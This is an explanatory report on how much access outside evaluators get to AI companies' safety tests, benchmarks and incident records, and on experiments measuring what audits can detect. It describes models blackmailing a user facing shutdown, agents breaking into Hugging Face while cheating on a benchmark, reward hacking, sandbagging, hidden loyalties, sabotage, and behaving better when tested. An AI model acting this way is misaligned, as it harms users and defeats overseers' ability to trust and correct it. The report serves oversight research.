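# Outside researchers' access to AI companies' safety evaluations, benchmark results and incident reports

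## What outsiders ask to see and how it reaches them

Companies that build advanced AI systems test them for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, measure how fast they improve, and keep records of what goes wrong. They keep most of this evidence internal, so governments, customers and outside researchers depend largely on what the companies choose to release, especially the system card, a document that reports a new model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. A few outside evaluators, who test AI systems or examine a company's evidence without working for it, have negotiated to see more.

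Company staff can see much more than outsiders. Outside readers of Anthropic's system card for its model Claude Opus 5.5 in autumn 2026 saw an estimate that AI development had sped up by a factor of at least 1.5, while Anthropic's staff could also look at results from unreleased models. About six weeks later, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit evaluator with deep access to Anthropic, published its own estimate that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. As Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), a person who sees only the released models can still argue that the pace has not changed, apart from one jump, but that argument fails once the unreleased models are included.

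### Three kinds of evidence

Safety evaluations test whether a model can do something dangerous or will do something its developer does not want. In one well-known test from 2025, Anthropic gave models access to a fictional user's emails, which revealed that he planned to shut the model down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair. Most coverage left out how the researchers produced this result. The study's lead author, Aengus Lynch, told Transformer for *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* that when a model proposed emailing the chief executive, the team added a line to the prompt putting the chief executive on a plane, and that they kept closing off options in this way. The result shows what a model can resort to when researchers have removed the alternatives, but it doesn't measure how often models blackmail people. The UK's AI Security Institute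 complained in the same year that many such tests lacked hypotheses and control conditions.

Summaries can also make a model look safer than it is. A model may fail a dangerous task because it lacks the ability, or because the testers gave it poor tools and gave up early, and the failed runs help to show which. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also points to companies that report results only with safeguards switched on, which reveals little about what happens once someone gets round them. The version tested matters too. When the group that became METR tested GPT-4 before its release, the published account, quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, included a warning that a reliable judgment would need the final model and the testers' own fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). Earlier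 checkpoints, the versions a company saves during training, also help because they can show when a behaviour appeared.

Good test results are also hard to interpret because a model may recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behave better than it would elsewhere. A low deception rate doesn't show whether the model is honest or has spotted the test. Apollo Research, another evaluator, raised this concern about the low deception rates of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues think full transcripts could help. A transcript records a run's inputs, actions and outputs, along with the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. A model sometimes remarks in its chain of thought that a scenario looks staged. The absence of such a remark is weaker evidence, since a model might recognise a test without writing so. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's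 chief scientist, expects models to become more aware of tests, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

Benchmark scores and other internal measurements track ability and progress. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Its scores can shift considerably with the scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and control software around a model, even when the model stays the same. A company that runs a benchmark many times can also report only its best run. Other measurements do not use a public benchmark. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki gives the company's log-perplexity, a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text in data it has not seen: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. Outsiders cannot check these figures without the test data and the model checkpoints behind them.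 Surveys can also be weak evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, found that a survey on model use offered little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

Incident reports record events in which an AI system caused harm, nearly did so, or acted outside its authorised limits. The largest case of 2026 began in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. METR proposes to investigate such events by reading the transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A company's summary can describe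 the one event that came to light, but investigators need the records of runs that nobody complained about to find out whether it was isolated or part of a pattern.

### How evidence leaves a company

Publication is the simplest route. The company chooses what to publish and when, and everyone gets the same text. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) object in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

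When evaluators test a model through an interface, the company lets them send it requests, often before release. They choose their own questions, which makes their work more independent, but they often have little time. Outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had about a week.

In document review under contract, the company makes the argument and the reviewer challenges it. METR (2025) received both unredacted and redacted drafts when it reviewed Anthropic's first sabotage risk report, which covers whether Claude models might covertly undermine the people using them. It could therefore judge both the argument and what the redactions would keep from public readers. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a later Anthropic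 risk report.

In an embedded assessment, evaluators work inside the company with access to its internal systems, staff and documents. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to versions of this in autumn 2026. METR's ideal, quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), is access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged that its arrangement would be narrower than METR's proposal. An evaluator may use several routes in the same year. METR's list of its 2026 work includes document reviews, a pre-release test of an OpenAI model, and three weeks in which a staff member attacked some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new weaknesses.

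All of these routes need the company's consent. Reporting laws can compel disclosure without it, although a government may keep what it receives confidential. A judge in a lawsuit can also make a company hand over internal records, usually late and often under confidentiality terms. A regulator's investigation, such as the US Federal Trade Commission's probe of AI companies, can compel documents too.

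### Black-box, white-box and documentary access

Black-box access lets researchers only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. White-box access lets them inspect the model's internal numbers and usually retrain it. These numbers are the weights, which are set during training, and the activations, which the model computes for each input. Documentary access gives researchers information about the model, such as test results, training records, source code, logs and incident reports. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) calls this "outside-the-box" access.

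*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as a minimum, which is consistent with the view that a rigorous audit needs more. Querying a model yields concrete evidence about that particular system, requires no theory of its inner workings, and is easy to repeat. The paper's claim that black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system behaves in practice is weaker, because a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being evaluated.

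Black-box testing can also miss rare events. If a model gives one particular harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who can only sample replies needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With access to log-probabilities, the logarithms of the chances the model assigns to each possible next piece of text, the tester can add up the values along that reply and get its probability directly. Charnock and colleagues call this intermediate level of access grey-box access, and they include in it fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data.

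Companies have reasons to limit this access. An evaluator could use log-probabilities to work out a model's size and architecture, and with full white-box access might even recover its weights. Evaluators who serve several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Secure arrangements also take staff time. Charnock and colleagues answer that evaluators can use many of these tools through an interface while the weights stay on the company's servers, and that confidentiality agreements and on-site work already protect secrets in other industries. Their argument is plausible but rests mostly on analogy, and they concede that some of the privacy-preserving tools are not yet efficient enough for large-scale use.

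### Two ladders

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define the term. To fill the gap, Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, each combining access to the model, information about it, and time.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with checkpoints, chain of thought, a version without harmlessness training, and safety filters that testers can switch off | Topics in and out of the training data; system prompt and tools; the company's assertions about its own tests; safeguards and their performance | At least 20 business days | Minor updates; models of low systemic risk |
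| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, control over sampling, log-probabilities and safety-filter responses | Adds tool configurations and run-time settings; detailed descriptions of test methods | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients (the signals that steer training), retraining towards an objective the evaluator sets, and full access to safety filters | Adds a breakdown of the training data; scaffold design; full internal test reports and transcripts; filter thresholds; rules on employees' access | More than 20 business days | Step-changes in capability; release decisions that depend on the results |

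By this measure, a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 is too short even for the lowest level of access. Only the highest level includes the company's internal transcripts, which would answer many of the doubts above. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model. That may be changing, since OpenAI agreed in November to let Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, analyse its models' internals.

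Brundage and colleagues grade how confident an auditor (an evaluator who checks a stated claim or rule) can justifiably be about a company.

| Level | Duration and access | What an auditor can detect | What can still escape | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access plus some output scores; limited documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled prompting; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Achievable already |
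| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access; samples of logs; records of computing use, decisions and incidents; wider interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in unsampled areas; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
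| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs; several independent teams; unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The levels of the two scales do not correspond. An evaluator could have every form of access in AL3 for two months, study one model thoroughly, and still fall far short of AAL-3, because the company may be running other models that the evaluator never saw. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for mistaking a correct finding about one part for a finding about the whole. This can also happen when the company changes a filter or adds a tool after the test, when components that are safe separately become unsafe in combination, or when the public product is well defended but the model weights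 are not.

They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and higher levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Even at AAL-2, auditors would still have to assume that nobody is actively deceiving them.

### Seeing evidence and publishing it

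Neither ladder covers what an evaluator may publish, which Anthropic's October 2026 scheme treats as a separate question. Evaluators in its first tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. Those in the second tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redaction of specified information. Third-tier evaluators, so far only METR, get access like an employee's and have much the same publication rights as those in the second.

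According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic says it does not publish everything because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Instead, it offers evaluators deep access, and the public gets their evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it does not reveal what was redacted.

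Other agreements divide control over publication differently. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each approved which non-public evidence could appear, but METR kept editorial control. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lets OpenAI request redactions of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if it establishes the point independently or OpenAI formally attests that it is true. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report that it declined.

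A person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that a company's most valuable secrets can also be the evidence that bears most directly on risk. In its report on the speedup at Anthropic, for example, METR publicly concluded that no observed bottleneck would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so readers have to take METR's word for that part.

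## Experiments on how access changes what an auditor can conclude

Deeper access is worthwhile only if it changes what people can reasonably conclude from an audit. In a hypothetical example, auditors examine 1,000 models, of which 100 (10%) have a serious hidden problem, and sound models always pass. A weak audit with a detection power of 30% catches 30 of the 100 bad models, and the other 70 pass along with the 900 sound ones. A clean report therefore lowers the chance that a model has a serious hidden problem only from 10% to 7.2% (70 of 970).

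With a detection power of 90%, only 10 bad models pass. They account for 10 of 910 clean reports, or 1.1%.

Now suppose the companies remove half of the stronger audit's bad findings before publication. The auditors caught 90 bad models, but the public sees clean reports for 45 of them, plus the 10 that the auditors missed. Of the 955 clean reports, 55 are for models with the problem, which puts the reader back at 5.8%. If p is the share of models with a problem, d the detection power and r the share of bad findings removed, the chance of a problem behind a clean report is:

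p(1 − d(1 − r)) / [p(1 − d(1 − r)) + (1 − p)]

Researchers can measure d only when they already know the right answer. In most of the experiments below, they therefore plant a problem in a model and test whether auditors with a given kind of access can find it.

### Trading access against data and computing power

Stephen Casper and co-authors argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that black-box audits are not enough. Because companies resist giving deeper access, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) asked in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* how much access an auditor needs, and whether more queries or more computing power could make up for a lack of it.

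The researchers trained small neural networks, called probes, to do the auditor's job. A probe receives whatever the auditor can see of a model and produces an estimate, such as how likely a reply is to be a lie. The researchers varied how far into the model the probe had access, how many queries it was given, and how many parameters (adjustable numbers) it had, which stood in for computing power. They trained probes for every combination and drew lines connecting those that performed equally well. If a line connects a probe with much access and few queries to one with little access and many queries, an auditor can trade access for queries.

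Neural networks compute in layers. In these experiments the least access meant seeing only the model's final answer. The next level added the numerical scores behind the answer, and further levels added the activations of the hidden layers, starting with the one closest to the output. The three tasks were quite different from each other:

| | Fairness gap | Manipulated responses | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
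| Question for the auditor | How far apart are a model's average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer report the model's real response to a query, or its response to another input? | Is a language model's reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers, which sort inputs into two classes | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
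| Probe size | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |

Access to the model's internals did little to improve estimates of the fairness gap, cutting the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. Larger probes cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, and more queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 once the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. This is to be expected, since the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which an auditor can estimate from outside by making more queries. For this kind of audit, a company that refuses access to internals could reasonably offer more queries instead.

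Results differed for detecting manipulated responses, where a dishonest developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen so that the prediction flips but the model's confidence looks similar. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes that saw only the final prediction stayed at about 0.50 however many queries or parameters they had, so neither could replace access. Access to the raw score raised the average AUROC by 0.08. Adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the first hidden layer by 0.05. This brought the average to only about 0.69, so even full access to the hidden layers often left the auditor unsure. Extra queries stopped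 helping much after about 100 per model.

Lie detection fell in between. The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and dishonest replies, and in the training set the models lied because they were instructed to. Access to the hidden layer closest to the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, while each further layer added 0.01 or less. More transcripts partly made up for having no access to hidden layers. With 3,000 transcripts, the probes scored 0.90 without hidden layers and 0.98 with one. With 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, they scored 0.92. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

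These averages hide large differences between models. From the reply text alone, the probes scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, and full access added 0.08 on Gemma and 0.21 on Mistral. Mistral also departed from the general pattern because deeper layers kept helping and extra data could make up for missing layers. A regulator who based an access requirement on Gemma could easily set it too low for Mistral.

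The probes did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With the most data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one test, where a user's harmful request pressured models into giving a different answer from their usual one, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. More training data made performance on new kinds of lies slightly worse on average, and more access also made it worse for some kinds. The explanation suggested in the paper is overfitting, meaning that the probes learned details of the training lies that do not apply elsewhere. I would put more weight on the 0.67 than on the 0.99, because an outside evaluator usually doesn't know in advance what kind of lie to look for.

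Goyal and colleagues point out that three tasks cannot represent every audit, and that the lie-detection task used benchmark data, which is tidier than the data in a real audit. A better-designed probe might score higher with the same access. But the probes learned from examples labelled with the correct answers, which an auditor facing a new model rarely has, so in that respect the scores overstate what a real audit would usually achieve.

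### The hidden-objective game and its successors

Samuel Marks and co-authors ran the best-known experiment with human auditors in 2025. They trained a language model to pursue a form of reward hacking and to keep that objective hidden. Reward hacking means seeking high scores in training at the expense of what the developers want. Four teams who didn't know the objective tried to find it, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the team that could only query the model did not.

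This fits the case that Casper and co-authors made, but it is weak evidence. Only one team lacked the deeper access, so its failure may have been partly due to skill or luck. The other teams got both the weights and the training data, so it is hard to tell which mattered.

Unlike human teams, AI agents can replay the game without remembering the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, describes an agent that solved the game in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its early guesses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Tools for reading the model's internals and a search tool for its training data were both key to winning. If these rates carried over to the invented example above, a clean report would lower the reader's estimate from 10% to 8.8% with a single agent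 and to 6.1% with the pooled agents. They may not carry over, partly because Anthropic tested the agents on the same game it used to develop them.

Sheshadri and colleagues tried the same approach on far more models and got a less favourable result for white-box tools. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI investigator then had ten guesses per attempt to identify the behaviour. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which was a black-box tool. A second AI model wrote many varied openings of text, the target model continued them outside the usual chat format, and the investigator read the results. Without the second model, the same technique did no better than ordinary conversation.

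White-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviours from documents describing them. But on models trained more strongly not to confess, the tools did three to four percentage points worse than ordinary conversation. One reason is that investigators often failed to use good evidence. In one case, the model cheated on impossible coding problems by hardcoding the expected test results. A tool picked out features related to competitive programming, but the investigator still asked generic questions about puzzles.

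*AuditBench* doesn't really contradict the earlier game. Its investigators had no access to training data, which had been important to winning that game. Its "black-box" access also includes dropping the chat format and writing the start of the model's reply, neither of which an ordinary chat window allows. An evaluator who wants to repeat the best result still has to negotiate for a fairly flexible interface.

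The UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic tested a harder problem, sandbagging, in which a model conceals how capable it is. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team of auditors examined five models, two of which underperformed on purpose. The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and probe the models' activations. They correctly identified one sandbagger but missed the other, and they wrongly flagged all three models that weren't sandbagging. The makers of those three models had given them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

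The auditors then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models. This let them find the sandbagger they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five models correctly, which is no better than random guessing. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. It also improved some of the other models, so improvement alone did not prove sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging before they measure dangerous abilities, whether or not anyone has detected it. Outside evaluators can do the same only if they have permission to fine-tune the model.

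The false accusations also affect the arithmetic, because the invented example assumed that sound models always pass. If auditors flag sound models as often as bad ones, the reader's estimate stays at 10% whether or not the report is clean.

All these experiments use artificially altered models, and how researchers alter them can affect which tools work. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that some existing test models had lost much of their general ability in training. In one set of small models, a tool that reads words off the model's activations worked better the more a test model resembled the original. A white-box tool may therefore look weak because the test model is damaged.

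The researchers also trained their own models with hidden medical biases, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients, and had an AI auditor investigate 163 of them. All three white-box tools helped with the racial bias, but one worsened the auditor's results on an age bias. The success of black-box audits correlated strongly (0.79) with how often a model mentioned the bias in its chain of thought. So an evaluator who can read the chain of thought may need little else for some problems, at least while models keep writing down their reasons.

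### Training data and transcripts

Most experiments so far compare ways of examining the model. Researchers have studied access to documents much less, though two studies from 2026 suggest it can be very valuable.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models of three sizes to favour a particular politician. If a user held extreme views that would benefit the politician, the model encouraged the user to act on them. Otherwise it behaved normally. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations designed to trigger it. The researchers then varied what the auditors knew. Auditors who knew only that models can have hidden objectives or secret loyalties never found the loyalty with any of five black-box techniques. Telling them what sort of conversation triggered the behaviour didn't help. Once they knew which politician to ask about, detection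 rates ranged from 0% to 17%, depending on the technique and the model.

Each of these rates comes from only 30 attempts, and a true success rate of nearly 10% could still produce zero successes in 30. But the auditors did badly even with a hint that real auditors are unlikely to get.

Looking at the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed the harmful examples into ordinary conversations, then had another AI model rate how concerning each example was in random samples of 100. When 12.5% of the data was harmful, five of the seven examples with the highest rating were harmful. When the share was 3.125%, one of three was. These numbers are small, but an investigator needs only one such example to know where to look. A more careful attacker might write training data that looks innocent, and Lamerton and Roger cite work suggesting that this is possible.

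The other study compares summaries of an audit with the transcripts behind them. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of Anthropic's pre-release audit. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, along with average scores and a summary report for each model. The scores and summaries exposed only one of the three saboteurs. A human researcher who read some of the highest-scoring transcripts identified all five models correctly within two hours.

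The evidence missing from the summary was in the transcripts. In one, a saboteur openly mentions in its reasoning a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic. The automated auditor had usually flagged such transcripts when it reviewed them individually, but it lost these findings when it combined thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. The effect on a reader of the summary is the same as in the invented example, where findings were removed, even though nobody meant to hide anything here.

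The experiment tested only one auditor, who does this job at Anthropic, and the sabotaging models did not try to hide what they were doing. Treutlein and colleagues also think these models would have stood out from the summaries alone if the harmless models had behaved as well as Anthropic's released models. But outside evaluators often receive this kind of summary, and the experiment gives them good reason to ask for at least the most suspicious transcripts.

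None of these experiments measures what incident reports or interviews with staff would add. Goyal and colleagues name documentation and logs as resources that their method could cover, but did not test them. Such tests would be hard to run. Researchers can plant a problem in a model fairly easily, but a fair test of interviews would need a company with a known problem, staff who know different parts of the story, and several teams of auditors who don't know the answer. For now, evidence on interviews and incident reports has to come from real investigations.

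### Evaluation awareness and the case for deeper access

The planted-problem experiments may also understate how hard it is to find problems, because few of the models in them were trying to detect whether they were being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing organisation AVERI, argues that evaluation awareness now makes black-box tests insufficient to detect deception and similar behaviour.

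Apollo's best evidence comes from an experiment with OpenAI on the model o3. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed reasoning about being tested from the model's chain of thought, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such reasoning. Nobody can run this experiment through an ordinary interface, because it requires editing the model's reasoning as it works.

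Anthropic's analysis of its model Mythos Preview found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness in 6.5% of cases and explicit mentions of it in 0.8%. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel (2026)* proposes that auditors check whether they can tell from a model's activations if it is in a test or in real use. The activations could contain this information without it affecting the model's behavior, so a positive result would only be a warning.

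At a rate of 13.2%, a black-box tester who ran 30 independent trials of o3 would have about a 99% chance of seeing at least one covert action. The test would badly understate how often the model misbehaves, but it would still reveal that it does. Black-box tests would miss the misbehavior entirely only if awareness of being tested pushed the rate close to zero, which did not happen here. Apollo's concern is mostly about more capable models, where awareness could have that effect.

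The finding of diminishing returns counts partly against Apollo. Goyal and colleagues found that one hidden layer provided nearly all the benefit for detecting lies, which suggests that an evaluator may not need to see every activation. Their probes also failed on unfamiliar lies, and a probe for evaluation awareness could fail on unfamiliar tests in the same way. But the models they studied were not trying to evade an audit, and the study only covers reading a model's internals, not changing them.

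*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents stronger evidence against relying on activations. The researchers collected unexpected behaviours that nobody had planted, such as a coding mistake caused by misleading parameter names. AI agents then had to predict whether a given change to the prompt would change the behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that had only the transcript. The tools' output often described both the behaviour and the relevant part of the prompt, but almost never identified a causal link between them.

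The paper warns that these behaviours were simpler than those in most safety investigations. It adds that the tools might still be useful for noticing when a model suspects it is being tested, which is one of Apollo's reasons for wanting them. To support claims about why a model did something, the paper recommends experiments that change the prompt or the activations and observe the result.

This evidence supports some of Apollo Research's requests better than others. Apollo asks for the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, activations, and a way to suppress a model's awareness of being tested. The o3 experiment and the sandbagging game both support letting evaluators intervene in a model by editing its reasoning or retraining it. The case for only reading activations is weaker because the results vary so much with the model and the problem.

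Apollo also proposes that outside evaluators get the same kinds of access as the company's own evaluators used, unless the company can show that the outside evaluators don't need it. This seems sensible because it ties access to methods the company itself found useful. It would not resolve companies' worries about trade secrets and security. Apollo suggests isolated environments for sensitive tests but leaves the technical details to others.

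## Researchers who have no agreement with a company

Everything Apollo asks for depends on a company agreeing to provide it, and most academic researchers have no such agreement. They have only the company's public documents, a paid account, and whatever its AI agents leave on the public internet. This is less access than the lowest level on Charnock and colleagues' scale.

### What a system card lets an outsider check

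The speedup estimate in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 is for work inside Anthropic, so a reader with a paid account can learn almost nothing about whether the estimate is right by questioning the model.

Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives a fuller breakdown for an older model, OpenAI's o3, from 2025. Researchers gave OpenAI a point for each item it had adequately disclosed in its public statements about o3. OpenAI earned one point on the first 29 items, which cover training data and computing power.

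OpenAI got that point for naming its web crawler, GPTBot, and explaining how website owners can block it. Outsiders can check this, since anyone who runs a website can look for GPTBot in its logs. OpenAI's other statements about its training data are too general to check. The system card mentions "diverse datasets" and "rigorous filtering", but OpenAI did not disclose how much data it used, which languages the data contained or how the filtering worked.

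Readers have to take the safety results largely on trust. OpenAI published the results of its risk tests and some evidence of how well its safeguards worked, but not the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. A researcher can write similar tests and run them on the public model. If the results differ from OpenAI's, the researcher usually can't tell whether the cause is the wording of the prompts, a later version of the model, a safety filter or a mistake by OpenAI.

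OpenAI did not disclose how much o3's training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers can't tell how much of a high score came from memorized answers.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The o3 report is part of a larger survey, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their flagship models, using 100 yes-or-no indicators. Thirty-four indicators concern the resources used to build the model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use afterwards.

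Seven companies prepared their own reports. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers searched public documents with help from an AI agent. Two people scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then contest their scores.

The agent's results suggest that public evidence is quite hard to find. On average, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information that they had found on eight. An academic working alone from one system card would probably overlook some evidence too.

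The companies scored 40.69 out of 100 on average. IBM came first with 95, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. Anthropic scored 46 (one passage of the paper gives 43), Google 41, Amazon 39 and OpenAI 35, while xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. The disclosures that matter most for judging safety evidence were uneven:

| What a company discloses | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
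| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Code and prompts to repeat its capability tests | 2 (AI21 Labs, IBM) |
| Overlap between training data and test data | 0 |
| Results of risk tests, published when the model is released | 4 (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM, OpenAI) |
| Code and prompts to repeat its risk tests | 1 (IBM) |
| Names of the outside parties it hires to evaluate risks | 5 (AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM, OpenAI) |
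| Tests of how well its safeguards work | 3 (Anthropic, IBM, OpenAI) |
| Code and prompts to repeat its tests of safeguards | 0 |

The average had been 58 in 2024, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the change as a decline in transparency. Some of the drop probably comes from changes in method. The researchers kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged, made several others stricter and added new companies, including two from China. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

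A company's score also depends on how much effort it puts into the survey. Companies gained almost ten points on average after responding to their initial scores. The Index measures only whether a company discloses something, so a false statement could earn the same point as a true one.

Wan and colleagues think companies say little about training data partly because of copyright lawsuits, and little about computing power because it gives them a competitive advantage. Publishing risk results could also make a company easier to sue. They still conclude from IBM's score that a company's own priorities matter more than these pressures. IBM is an imperfect comparison, though. It put the total cost of one of its Granite models at about $10 million, and a company that has spent far more on a model may have more to lose by describing how it built it.

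The evidence on security is more persuasive. Eight of the 13 companies describe how they protect their models' weights from theft. Anthropic and Google are among them, although both cite security as a reason for withholding other information.

Two reporting standards proposed in 2025 could make published results more useful without giving anyone new access. STREAM, by Tegan McCaslin and co-authors, covers tests of chemical and biological risk. A company following it would describe how it built and scored a test, how hard it tried to bring out the model's abilities, how people performed on the same test, and how the results support the company's conclusions. Audit cards, proposed by Leon Staufer and co-authors, record who carried out an evaluation, what it covered, what methods and access the evaluators had, and who reviewed the work.

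With that information, a reader could notice that a model had failed a dangerous task only because the testers gave it poor tools. The reader would still rely on the company's description of the test.

### Account bans, safe harbours and changing models

Researchers who want to run their own safety tests often have to make the kind of request that AI companies prohibit. All 13 companies in the Index publish a list of prohibited uses. Testing whether a model will help with a weapon, for example, requires asking it to. The company may then suspend the researcher's account, and its terms may allow it to sue.

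In 2024, Shayne Longpre and co-authors proposed legal and technical protections for outside researchers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Companies would promise not to sue researchers who work in good faith and report what they find responsibly. They would also protect these researchers from account suspension, for instance by letting an independent body such as a university vouch for them. Vouching matters because a company can't tell from a prompt whether the sender is a researcher or someone who actually wants a weapon. But a researcher without a well-known institution might still struggle to get protection.

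*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and another group of co-authors, addresses what happens after a researcher finds a flaw. It recommends a standard form for reporting flaws, company programmes that accept a wide range of reports and protect the people who send them, and a shared system for passing reports on. Sharing is useful because a technique that gets past one company's safeguards may also work on another's.

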